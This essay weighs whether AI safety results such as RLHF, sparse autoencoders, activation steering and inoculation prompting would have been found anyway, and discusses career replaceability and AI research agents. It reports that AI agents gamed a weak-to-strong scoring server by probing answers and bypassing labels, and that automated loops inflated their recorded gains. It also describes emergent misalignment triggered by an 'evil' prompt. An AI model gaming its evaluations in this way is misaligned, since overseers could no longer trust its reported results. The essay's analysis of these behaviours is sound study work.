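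If no company wants a result today, someone else can still find it later, but perhaps not in time. Suppose that in 2027 a safety researcher finds a way to detect hidden aims in a model. Without that researcher, companies would have ignored the problem until a public failure in 2029 and solved it in 2030. The researcher sped up the result by three years, during which companies would otherwise have been running models with no way to check them for hidden aims.

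## Would RLHF and other alignment results have been found without safety researchers?

Nobody has measured how likely a capabilities researcher is to discover alignment results, but for a few well-known results we can look up who else was close to finding them. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

In RLHF, people compare several outputs from a model and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model is then trained by trial and error, with the reward model scoring each attempt. People need to judge only a small fraction of the attempts, which makes it practical to train on human judgement.

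### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking contractors which of two short video clips looked better. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They hoped the method would help align AI systems' objectives with people's values. They followed the basic approach of two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which had handled only much simpler tasks, and described their main contribution as scaling it up to deep learning.

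*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early language model. For the simpler tasks, the researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 human comparisons, and it could score two million practice attempts. OpenAI's alignment team later used RLHF on GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI (2022) then trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. At least nine of InstructGPT's twenty authors appear in ChatGPT's credits.

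### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021, defended that research in 2023 against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more profitable. He thought others were certain to adopt RLHF, or something equally good, once it mattered commercially. In his view, training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have made something similar without the earlier safety work.

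One objection was that if all this is true, the research made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. More ambitious safety methods need the same machinery as RLHF, so having RLHF earlier let researchers start on those methods earlier. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

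This reply is sound in principle, since a result that is certain to be found anyway can still be worth having sooner. But Christiano also conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. Researchers who had RLHF early therefore had to wait for larger models to take some of the next steps, which reduces the value of the speed-up.

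### Did any other laboratory build its own?

A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between them. The critic excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The interval between the GPT-3 API and ChatGPT was actually longer, at nearly two and a half years. OpenAI announced its API, which lets developers use its models, on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020) and confirmed that September that it featured GPT-3. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. DeepMind published two RLHF systems in the last nine months of that interval, so the longer wait does not strengthen the critic's argument as it would have if the other laboratories had still done nothing.

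The first was GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with supporting quotations (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). The second was Sparrow, a chatbot (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Between these two papers, Anthropic published one on its own assistant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

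| System | Published in 2022 | Developer | Used RLHF | Link to OpenAI's earlier RLHF work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | January | Google | No | None needed |
| GopherCite | March | DeepMind | Yes | Geoffrey Irving worked on both |
| InstructGPT | March | OpenAI | Yes | Same company |
| Anthropic's assistant | April | Anthropic | Yes | Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT |
| BlenderBot 3 | August | Meta | No | None needed |
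| Sparrow | September | DeepMind | Yes | Geoffrey Irving worked on both |

So the critic's claim is wrong if DeepMind counts as a capabilities-focused laboratory, but the table supports the concern behind it. Every developer that used RLHF employed someone who had worked on it at OpenAI. Menick and colleagues also followed OpenAI's published method. GopherCite shows that a rival could adopt RLHF within two years of GPT-3's release, but it provides little evidence about whether that rival would have invented it.

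Google and Meta had come fairly close to RLHF. Both collected people's ratings of their chatbots' replies. According to Glaese and colleagues, Google used supervised learning and ranking for LaMDA instead of reinforcement learning. Ranking means generating several replies and showing the one that scores best. This is the sort of substitute Christiano had in mind.

### How good were the substitutes?

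InstructGPT's evaluation gives some idea of how much RLHF added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on human demonstrations about 73% of the time. OpenAI also trained models on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions and assembled in 2021. Labellers preferred these models to the demonstration model only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. Christiano's "nearly as well" therefore seems a little overstated, although preference rates don't measure how many customers a product would have lost.

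The critic thought RLHF was particularly useful for stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner. Sparrow's results offer some support. People who deliberately tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, much less often than with versions trained without reinforcement learning. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in February 2023. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and poor training data could also explain the behaviour.

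RLHF probably wasn't the only reason ChatGPT succeeded. Developers could already use instruction-following models through OpenAI's API, and these had attracted far less public attention. ChatGPT was free and had a simple chat window. A chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, might also have been popular, particularly with people who had never used a language model.

The two sides' estimates of the effect on AI progress were closer than you would expect from their argument. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, highly capable AI would arrive one to four weeks later, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses covered the whole product, so the part due to RLHF would be smaller.

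### When the idea arrived and when companies used it

As with natural selection, the answer depends on which version of the result we mean. People outside AI safety found the idea of training a text generator on a learned model of human judgement at the same time. In September 2019, Böhm, Gao and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, in which they learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train summarisation systems by reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues, who published OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language models that same month, describe this as concurrent work.

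The mathematics is nearly identical as well. If a reward model gives two outputs the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Christiano's and Böhm's teams both fitted their reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians had used for paired comparisons since 1952. Böhm's team, based mainly in Darmstadt, wanted better summaries. The usual automatic score, which counts the phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, could hardly distinguish good summaries from mediocre ones. This gave the team a reason, unrelated to AI risk, to use human ratings as a better target.

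Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also borrowed a technique from outsiders. They penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and credited the method to Natasha Jaques and colleagues. That group's *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), published two months before OpenAI's paper, trained chatbots on preferences implied by people's conversations with them. Without OpenAI's paper, the basic idea would still have been available at almost the same date.

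Safety researchers probably did more to speed up the second version of the result, a large, general-purpose assistant trained with RLHF. Böhm and colleagues worked on one task and did not retrain a large language model. We know of no company that went from research like theirs to an assistant without OpenAI's papers or former staff. Even with the method published, GopherCite appeared 21 months after GPT-3's release. Christiano says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

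Adoption was slow before ChatGPT, but the delay might not have lasted, because a popular chatbot would have given thousands of engineers a reason to improve on training by imitation. A delay of one to three years in bringing RLHF to products seems plausible, while ten years seems very unlikely. This is a judgement, since the research was published and we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

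It also assumes that only the RLHF researchers were missing. Without any safety researchers at all, the history of AI might have been quite different, because worries about AI risk helped motivate founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-3 might have come later too. RLHF could then have arrived years later without a longer gap between the first capable language models and their training with RLHF.

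### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability research in 2023, when the usual view was that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

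In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published a paper on sparse autoencoders for language models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs about three weeks later. Anthropic's work was clearly under way by then, so without the first paper the method would have appeared only a few weeks later.

But both groups consisted largely of safety researchers who read the same things. Anthropic had suggested a similar approach in 2022, and Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had posted early results with two colleagues that December. The two groups' work is therefore good evidence that another safety researcher would have found the result, but very weak evidence about whether anyone else would have.

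In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun used dictionary learning, a closely related method, to break a language model's internal activity into features that people could interpret. Olshausen had helped develop the underlying mathematics in the 1990s to study vision, and LeCun is a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. Outsiders thus found much of the result two and a half years before safety researchers did, but few people took it up. Safety researchers' work in turning it into a research programme seems harder to replace than their discovery of it.

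### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher records the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", subtracts the second record from the first, and adds the difference to the model's activity while it writes something else. The text then shifts towards the first prompt.

Several groups published versions of this method in 2023. Alexander Turner and colleagues, who were interested in alignment, posted theirs in May. In June, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard used a similar method to make a model's answers more truthful. In October, Andy Zou and colleagues, including researchers at the Center for AI Safety, described a broader family of methods. That same month, two teams studying how models learn from examples, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, separately found that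 they could extract a vector representing a task and insert it elsewhere to make the model perform that task.

Outsiders had started even earlier. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted "steering vectors" to control what a model writes. In 2019 a team that included Sumanth Dathathri and researchers at Uber had used small classifiers to adjust a model's internal activity so that it wrote on a chosen topic or in a chosen tone. They wanted controllable text, which has obvious commercial uses.

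Of the results considered here, steering has the strongest evidence that capabilities researchers would have found it anyway. It also shows that who counts as a safety researcher can change over time. Dathathri made a steering discovery in 2019 for reasons other than safety but later worked on Sparrow, and so might appear on a list of safety researchers compiled in 2022.

### A pair from 2025

A model trained to write insecure code can start to behave maliciously on unrelated tasks, a problem called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents a simple remedy. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it afterwards. The model then rarely behaves that way.

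However, the behaviour returns if someone tells the model "You are evil", and to some extent even if they tell it "You write secure code".

Two teams, one of them Nevan Wichers and colleagues, published the same method in the same week in October 2025. The teams call each other's work concurrent, but they used the same name for the method, so they must have been in contact before publication. The release dates therefore don't show when each team had the idea. Both teams were working on safety.

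One pair of finders is not enough to show that only safety researchers would have found inoculation prompting. We chose the case because safety researchers found it, so only the second finder is informative. If capabilities researchers make up half of the effective field for a result, there is still a 50% chance that the second finder also works on safety. With five independent pairs, the chance that all five second finders work on safety would be about 3%.

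An earlier method, control tokens, also shared some of the logic of inoculation prompting. Control tokens are labels that developers attach to training text so that a model learns to produce a particular kind of writing when the label is present. Ouyang and colleagues mention them in their review of ways to make models less harmful, and researchers had used them to make chatbots safer by 2020. Inoculation prompting adds the finding that an ordinary instruction can confine a bad trait that would otherwise spread to unrelated tasks. Whether outsiders had nearly found inoculation prompting depends on how much of the result consists of that added finding.

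### No second finder: logical induction

In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that then specialised in the theory of AI alignment, published an algorithm called logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, such as a claim about the trillionth digit of π. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited amount.

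We know of nobody who found the algorithm independently in the following ten years. That could mean it was highly original or that hardly anyone was looking. We can't tell which from the lack of a known rediscovery alone, because a hundred people searching for a hard result may be no more likely to find it than ten people searching for an easier one.

The lack of similar algorithms from other researchers since publication is even less informative, because anyone who wanted one could use Garrabrant's. The years before 2016 are better evidence of whether someone else would have found it. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed in 1967 how someone with limited time to reason should assign probabilities to logical claims, and others occasionally returned to the problem. The main mathematical tools, including betting arguments and a fixed-point theorem from 1911, had existed for decades. The problem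 therefore stayed open for about half a century with the tools available, but few people worked on it and there was little reward for solving it.

The wait was probably due more to lack of interest than to difficulty, though the idea of judging probabilities by whether efficient traders could exploit them was a substantial step. If the problem was neglected, a new commercial use could have led someone else to the result within a few years, but more researchers would have helped much less if it needed an unusual idea.

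### What would give a rate

People outside AI safety had found something close to RLHF, sparse autoencoders and activation steering, but not, as far as we know, logical induction or inoculation prompting. Even in a random sample, three in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and these five cases are not a random sample. Famous results leave better records and attract more people looking for precursors, and a method becomes famous partly because many people want it.

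A publication date doesn't show how long a team had worked in private or whether two papers were released together by agreement. Researchers' stated motives depend partly on their audience. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, said they wanted to make reinforcement learning both "practical and safe", which would appeal to either field. A citation shows that a team knew of earlier work by the time it published, but not when the team learned of it, and a team may know of work it doesn't cite.

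A better study would draw safety papers at random from a single year and check whether anyone else reached the same result within, say, three years. The researchers would define "the same result" before searching and classify each finder by their earlier publications. They would also need to record when each team started and what it had already read. The study would still miss people who stopped when the first paper appeared, so it would give a lower bound on how many of the results were replaceable. It could give separate figures for RLHF-like problems, which many companies want to solve, and for problems like logical induction.

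## If someone else would take the job, would they find the same result?

People who want to do good through research often ask who would take a job if they turned it down, but the answer doesn't settle whether anyone else would find the results they would have found. *Job replaceability* is the degree to which another person hired for the same post would do equally good work. It depends mainly on the other applicants, whereas result replaceability depends on everyone who might work on the problem.

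| | Others would soon find the result | Nobody else is close to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Post easy to fill | An engineer who makes a chatbot harder to jailbreak, at a company with many qualified applicants | Claude Shannon, one of many able mathematicians at Bell Labs, who developed information theory |
| Post hard to fill | A specialist on the Irvine team, whose structure of cytochrome P450cam came out two months before the Leiden team's | Scott Garrabrant, who worked out logical induction with four colleagues at a small institute |

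Deciding where each case belongs takes judgement. Bell Labs could probably have found another good mathematician in the 1940s, but that person would probably have worked on something other than a general theory of information. The Irvine laboratory might have spent a year looking for someone with the right skills, but biologists would have had the structure from Leiden long before then.

The two kinds of replaceability are most closely linked when the job determines the research problem. If the head of a laboratory assigns the problem and supplies the equipment, a new recruit will work on the same problem and may well find the same result. An equally able recruit who is free to choose may do equally valuable work on a different problem and never find that result.

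### The argument from replaceability

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made the best-known version of the argument. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Many people want such jobs, so if Sophie turned hers down, someone almost as good would do it. If that person would save nine lives a week, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. If she instead took a highly paid job and gave away most of her salary, nearly all of her donations would be additional, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have kept the money.

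MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. Replaceability accounted for only a factor of two. The other factor of 20 came from assuming that the donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be much more complex than in his example.

An early 80,000 Hours post, *Just what is making a difference*, argued that most people who take a competitive "ethical" job make a difference of "almost zero". The organisation later marked the post as out of date, and in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view. It feared that it had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

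The apology gave several reasons why the difference may be far from zero. If the first choice says no, the employer may leave the post empty or hire a much worse candidate. If the first choice says yes, the next candidate may go on to do something else useful.

People also use the argument to excuse harmful work. MacAskill argued that a petrochemical engineer might cause no additional harm, since someone else would do the job anyway. The 2015 article replies that being responsible for half of a large harm still means being responsible for a large harm. It adds that most non-consequentialist theories, which don't judge acts by their results alone, forbid harming someone even if that person would be harmed anyway. In research, the argument can also fail because the other person might have worked on a different problem. A capabilities researcher could then bring a dangerous result forward by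 years, even if the company would have hired someone else.

### What the other candidate does instead

Suppose that Sophie's replacement, if she takes the job, will save six lives a week somewhere else. Sophie's choice then adds seven lives, not one: the ten she saves, minus the nine her replacement would have saved in her job, plus the six. (This leaves out whatever Sophie would have done otherwise.)

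But if the replacement would have left another post to take Sophie's, someone would have had to fill that post too. Benjamin Todd, MacAskill's co-founder, called this the "Iteration Effect" in a thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012). Suppose five equally important posts are held by people who would save 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 lives a week in any of them, and an outsider would save 5. If the best person leaves and everyone else moves up, the outsider takes the last post and the field saves 5 fewer lives a week. Comparing the best person only with their immediate replacement gives a loss of 1, because it leaves out the loss of 1 at each of the other four posts.

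In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a recorded conversation, Todd points out that two of the effects of taking a job tend to offset each other. If nobody else could do the job, you add all of its value, but if someone equally good could do it, you free that person to do something else.

Arden Koehler objected that this fails when good posts are scarce. If there are only a hundred ways to do valuable work on a problem and all of them are taken, the person you displace can't find other valuable work on it. Todd agreed that this would make people more replaceable, though the displaced person could still earn money and donate some of it.

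Even when suitable posts exist, candidates may not find them. *More sharing of top candidates*, a 2025 memo to leaders of charities and research groups, proposed that employers pass on the names of finalists who get no offer. It called this an underused way to improve hiring, which suggests that many runners-up search on their own.

### When money, mentors or applicants are scarce

According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), when one more person becomes willing to do a kind of job, the number of those jobs usually rises by between zero and one, depending on what limits hiring.

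When money is the limit, one more applicant pushes pay down slightly. Employers can then afford more posts, while some workers leave for better-paid jobs elsewhere. If a small fall in pay leads employers to create d posts and s workers to leave, the newcomer adds

d / (d + s)

posts. If employers would create three posts for every worker who left, that is 0.75 of a post. The article expects less than half a post in banking or consultancy, where workers can easily move to other industries, and more than half in charities, where people care more about the work than the pay. A reader's reply to Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* suggests a range of 0.2 to 0.8. A charity with a fixed grant for one post at a fixed salary can't respond in this way, so a new applicant there adds nothing to the number of posts.

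When a shortage of mentors limits the number of posts, an extra applicant also adds almost none, because each mentor can supervise only so many people. MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety research, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. At that ratio, one more mentor makes room for about one more fellow per cohort. An experienced researcher who agrees to mentor may therefore enlarge the field more than another applicant would.

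When there are too few suitable applicants, employers hire everyone who is good enough, and a post stays empty if someone turns it down. One more good applicant therefore adds nearly one filled post. In 2020 Todd thought technical AI safety was in this position, because many groups had money to spare and anyone above the required standard could usually get a job.

Since then, newcomers have come to outnumber the listed technical jobs several times over, and in 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. But in January 2026 MATS described the field as "talent-constrained". Both can be true if the field has more beginners than jobs for them but too few people who can lead a project or supervise others.

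A job can attract many strong applicants even when few of them meet the employer's standard. Koehler and colleagues report that more than a hundred applicants with very strong CVs entered a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety among other causes. The foundation tried out about twelve of them and hired five, although it had billions of dollars. Todd concluded that it was short of suitable candidates, because it would probably have hired more people if more had met its standard, while some observers concluded that it had plenty of talent to choose from. The round took place in 2018 and was for general research analysts, so it is only indirect evidence about safety researchers today.

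### How far ahead is the first choice?

More applicants don't always make the best one easier to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes simulations of applicant pools of different sizes. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, the gap can keep growing as more people apply, because each new applicant may nearly match the current best but may also be much better.

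When a programme has many places, anyone who drops out is replaced by the best applicant who was rejected. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 120 places, and that the logarithm of their ability has a standard deviation of 1. The 120th applicant will typically be only about half a percent better than the 121st, so replacing the last person admitted makes almost no difference. The best applicant will typically be about 30% better than the second, but the second already has a place. If the best applicant drops out, the programme gains the 121st, who is less than a seventh as good.

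This assumes that selectors can rank people accurately. Ranking errors bring the first and second choices closer in true ability, since the person ranked second may be better. Self-selection can also narrow the gap, because people who would be bad at a job often don't apply and the very best may want something more senior.

Employers report large gaps in value between their first and second choices for a job. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees of a 2024 meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The median estimate was that the first choice was worth $50,000 more than the second for a junior post and $225,000 more for a senior one. The mean for senior posts was about $455,000, so a few respondents must have given much higher figures.

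The gap between an employer's first and second choices is roughly a third of the value of filling the post. Taken literally, this means an employer should be almost as happy to have its first choice for two-thirds of the week as its second choice full-time, at the same salary. That may be true of a senior researcher who sets a team's direction, but I doubt it for most junior posts. Employers have seen their first choice at work and can only imagine the second, and they might reverse the ranking if they ran the round again with different tests. The respondents also led many kinds of organisation, not only safety groups.

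### A worked example

Anna has two offers. One is a job at an AI company, working on a popular safety problem. The other is a small grant to work on a neglected problem, which nobody else will take up if she declines. If she turns down the company, it will hire Ben. If she joins the company, Ben will take a university job that would otherwise stay empty.

Suppose results are useful only if someone finds them within five years. The table gives the value of the results each person would find in that time, and the chance that people other than Anna and Ben would find them anyway. This chance must exclude Ben because the comparison already includes what he would find in Anna's place.

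| Who does what | Value of the results | Chance that others find them in time | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at the company | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Ben at the university | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Ben at the company | 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Anna on the grant | 4 | 10% | 3.6 |

Anna and Ben together add 4.5 if she joins the company and 5.2 if she takes the grant. So she does slightly more good with the grant, even though she would be better than Ben at the company job and her results there would be worth more.

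Anna would get quite different answers if she stopped the calculation early. If she counts only her own results at the company, joining it seems to add 10. Subtracting what Ben would do there reduces this to 2. Subtracting what she could do with the grant makes it −2, so the company looks like the wrong choice. Adding Ben's university work makes it +3, so the company looks right again. Discounting all four results then gives the correct figure, −0.7.

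Ben's availability counts in favour of the company. Joining the company is worse than taking the grant by 0.7, but the gap would be 1.6 if nobody else could do the job, because Ben would then be at the university whatever Anna chose. By taking the job, Anna keeps Ben at the university, where he adds more than he would on a crowded problem.

The answer also depends heavily on the chance that others would find the company's results, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were below 45%, Anna should join the company. She would therefore learn more by finding out who else is working on the problem than by asking how far ahead of Ben she came in the interviews.

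Employers can make a similar calculation. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that the valuable work a candidate would do elsewhere counts against hiring them. A company that knew about Anna's grant and cared only about the total might offer the job to Ben.

### When several people are each sufficient

Suppose ten safety researchers would each find the same method by the same date. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each makes a difference of zero. These differences add up to zero, yet if all ten left, nobody would have the method. A field can therefore be valuable even if each of its members is replaceable.

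Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. If either would have done so without the other, neither made any difference on his own. Sempere recommends dividing the credit by the Shapley value, a method from game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which people could join one at a time. If Newton joins first, he adds all of calculus and Leibniz adds nothing, and the reverse holds if Leibniz joins first, so each gets half the credit.

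The shares always add up to the total, and people who contribute equally get equal shares. Suppose an organisation has a post worth 100 and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. An applicant adds something only if the organisation arrives first and the applicant second. This happens in one out of every twelve possible orders, so each applicant gets 8.3 and the organisation gets 75. The usual comparison would give each applicant nothing and the organisation 100.

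Shapley values are useful for sharing out credit, but they can be a poor guide to choosing a problem. Suppose two laboratories can each work on a popular result worth 3, which either would certainly find, or a neglected one worth 1. If both choose the popular result, each has a Shapley value of 1.5. A laboratory that moved to the neglected one would get only 1, so neither moves, although a move would raise the total from 3 to 4. The ordinary comparison gives the right answer, since a laboratory that stays adds nothing and one that moves adds 1. This example contradicts Sempere's informal proof that people who maximise their Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total.

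Ordinary comparisons also go wrong when people choose between separate projects and a shared one. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each do a project worth 10 alone, or join a shared project worth 100 that needs all twenty. Each can truthfully say that the shared project would lose 100 without them, so they all join and together produce 100 instead of 200. Once the other nineteen have committed, each person is right to stay, but the twenty could have avoided the mistake by comparing the two plans as a group before anyone joined.

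## Do thousands of AI research agents count as thousands of researchers?

Thousands of AI research agents can run as many experiments as thousands of researchers, but they may try far fewer ideas. People hired by a laboratory bring different training and hunches, while the AI agents it adds are usually copies of one model and tend to start with similar ideas. A thousand copies may therefore count as a thousand researchers in the search for results that the model tends to look for, but add almost nothing to the search for other results.

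### Nine copies of Claude

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this with today's models, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether the strong model can outperform the weaker one.

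The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered three quarters of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents recovered 97% within five days. Each had its own workspace, and they could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and send predictions to a server for scoring. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing.

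We can't work out from these figures how many researchers an agent is worth. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. And the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so they were partly practising on the test.

The agents' best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements too crudely. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective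 method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% on the chat task, so the method that reached 97% seems not to have been tried in production.

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, which made the teacher's labels unnecessary. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were right. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Cheap agents can therefore leave their users with a lot of checking to do.

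### How many methods did they try?

Each of the nine agents had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine without these suggestions. These agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 70% of the gap, almost three times as much as the human researchers had.

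To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, including self-training, data filtering and ensembles (which combine several models). At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents using family i. If all nine agents use the same family, H is zero. If each uses a different one, H is 3.17 bits. Suppose six agents work on self-training, two on ensembles and one on data filtering. H is then 1.22 bits, and 2 to the power of 1.22 is about 2.3, so the team is as varied as one that divides itself equally among 2.3 families.

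In the team without suggestions, entropy soon collapsed as the agents gathered around a few families, especially self-training. The other team stayed spread out.

There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference in their scores. The families are also broad, and two agents can do quite different things that both count as self-training. The agents without suggestions may have converged because they read each other's posts on the forum, which both teams had, rather than because they would have had the same ideas anyway. But when Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. This suggests that much of the convergence comes from the model.

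If AI research agents mostly repeat a shared approach, more copies add little variety. By the copying formula, 10,000 agents that repeat a shared approach 99.9% of the time make only about 11 separate searches.

### Ten copies with fewer ideas than one

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents that tried to improve a program for training a small language model within strict limits on size and time. Each team ran 200 experiments from the same starting point. To measure how varied the proposals were, Ning and colleagues grouped them by wording and used entropy to calculate how many equally common groups would give the same variety.

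| Team | Effective number of distinct proposals | Improvements found | Fall in the model's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62 | 14 | 0.52% |
| Ten agents with identical instructions | 41 | 10 | 0.60% |
| Ten specialists | 135 | 16 | 0.73% |
| Ten specialists without shared records | 122 | 3 | 0.33% |

Over the same number of experiments, ten identical agents made fewer distinct proposals than one agent did. But they ran those experiments about seven times as fast, so they could find a result earlier than a single agent would have.

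Each specialist worked on one part of the program, such as its architecture or its data. Without records of earlier experiments, their work was still almost as varied, but they found only three improvements. They also exceeded the time limit in 62% of their experiments, compared with 19% when they could see what had already failed.

Each team ran only once, and the differences in final error are small. Grouping proposals by their wording may also overstate how varied the specialists' proposals are, because someone who works on data will use different words from someone who works on architecture.

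Agents can also become repetitive while appearing to stay varied. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated research loops, in which a model edits a training program, runs it, keeps the edit if the score improves and then tries again. When the loops ran for 500 rounds on four tasks, the edited lines of code remained as different from each other as ever, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50–70% as the loops kept returning to a few familiar adjustments.

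These adjustments often raised the score but improved little else. By round 300, the loop's recorded gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as its gains on separate tests. An agent that runs ten times as long may therefore add many fewer than ten times as many ideas, and some of its later discoveries may not be real improvements.

### Do other companies' models look elsewhere?

If models from different companies tended to propose different hypotheses, competition between companies would supply the missing variety. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), using twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper.

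Bisht and colleagues converted the hypotheses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. For the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for two from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from a single model were as varied as 2.9 completely different ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised that figure only to 3.6. In biology, it rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

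Ten materials scientists who had just read the same paper might also produce far fewer than ten distinct hypotheses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier study whose method Bisht and colleagues followed. The earlier study did not measure how similar people's answers would be. Answers to one prompt also share a subject, so they look alike on this measure even when their ideas differ.

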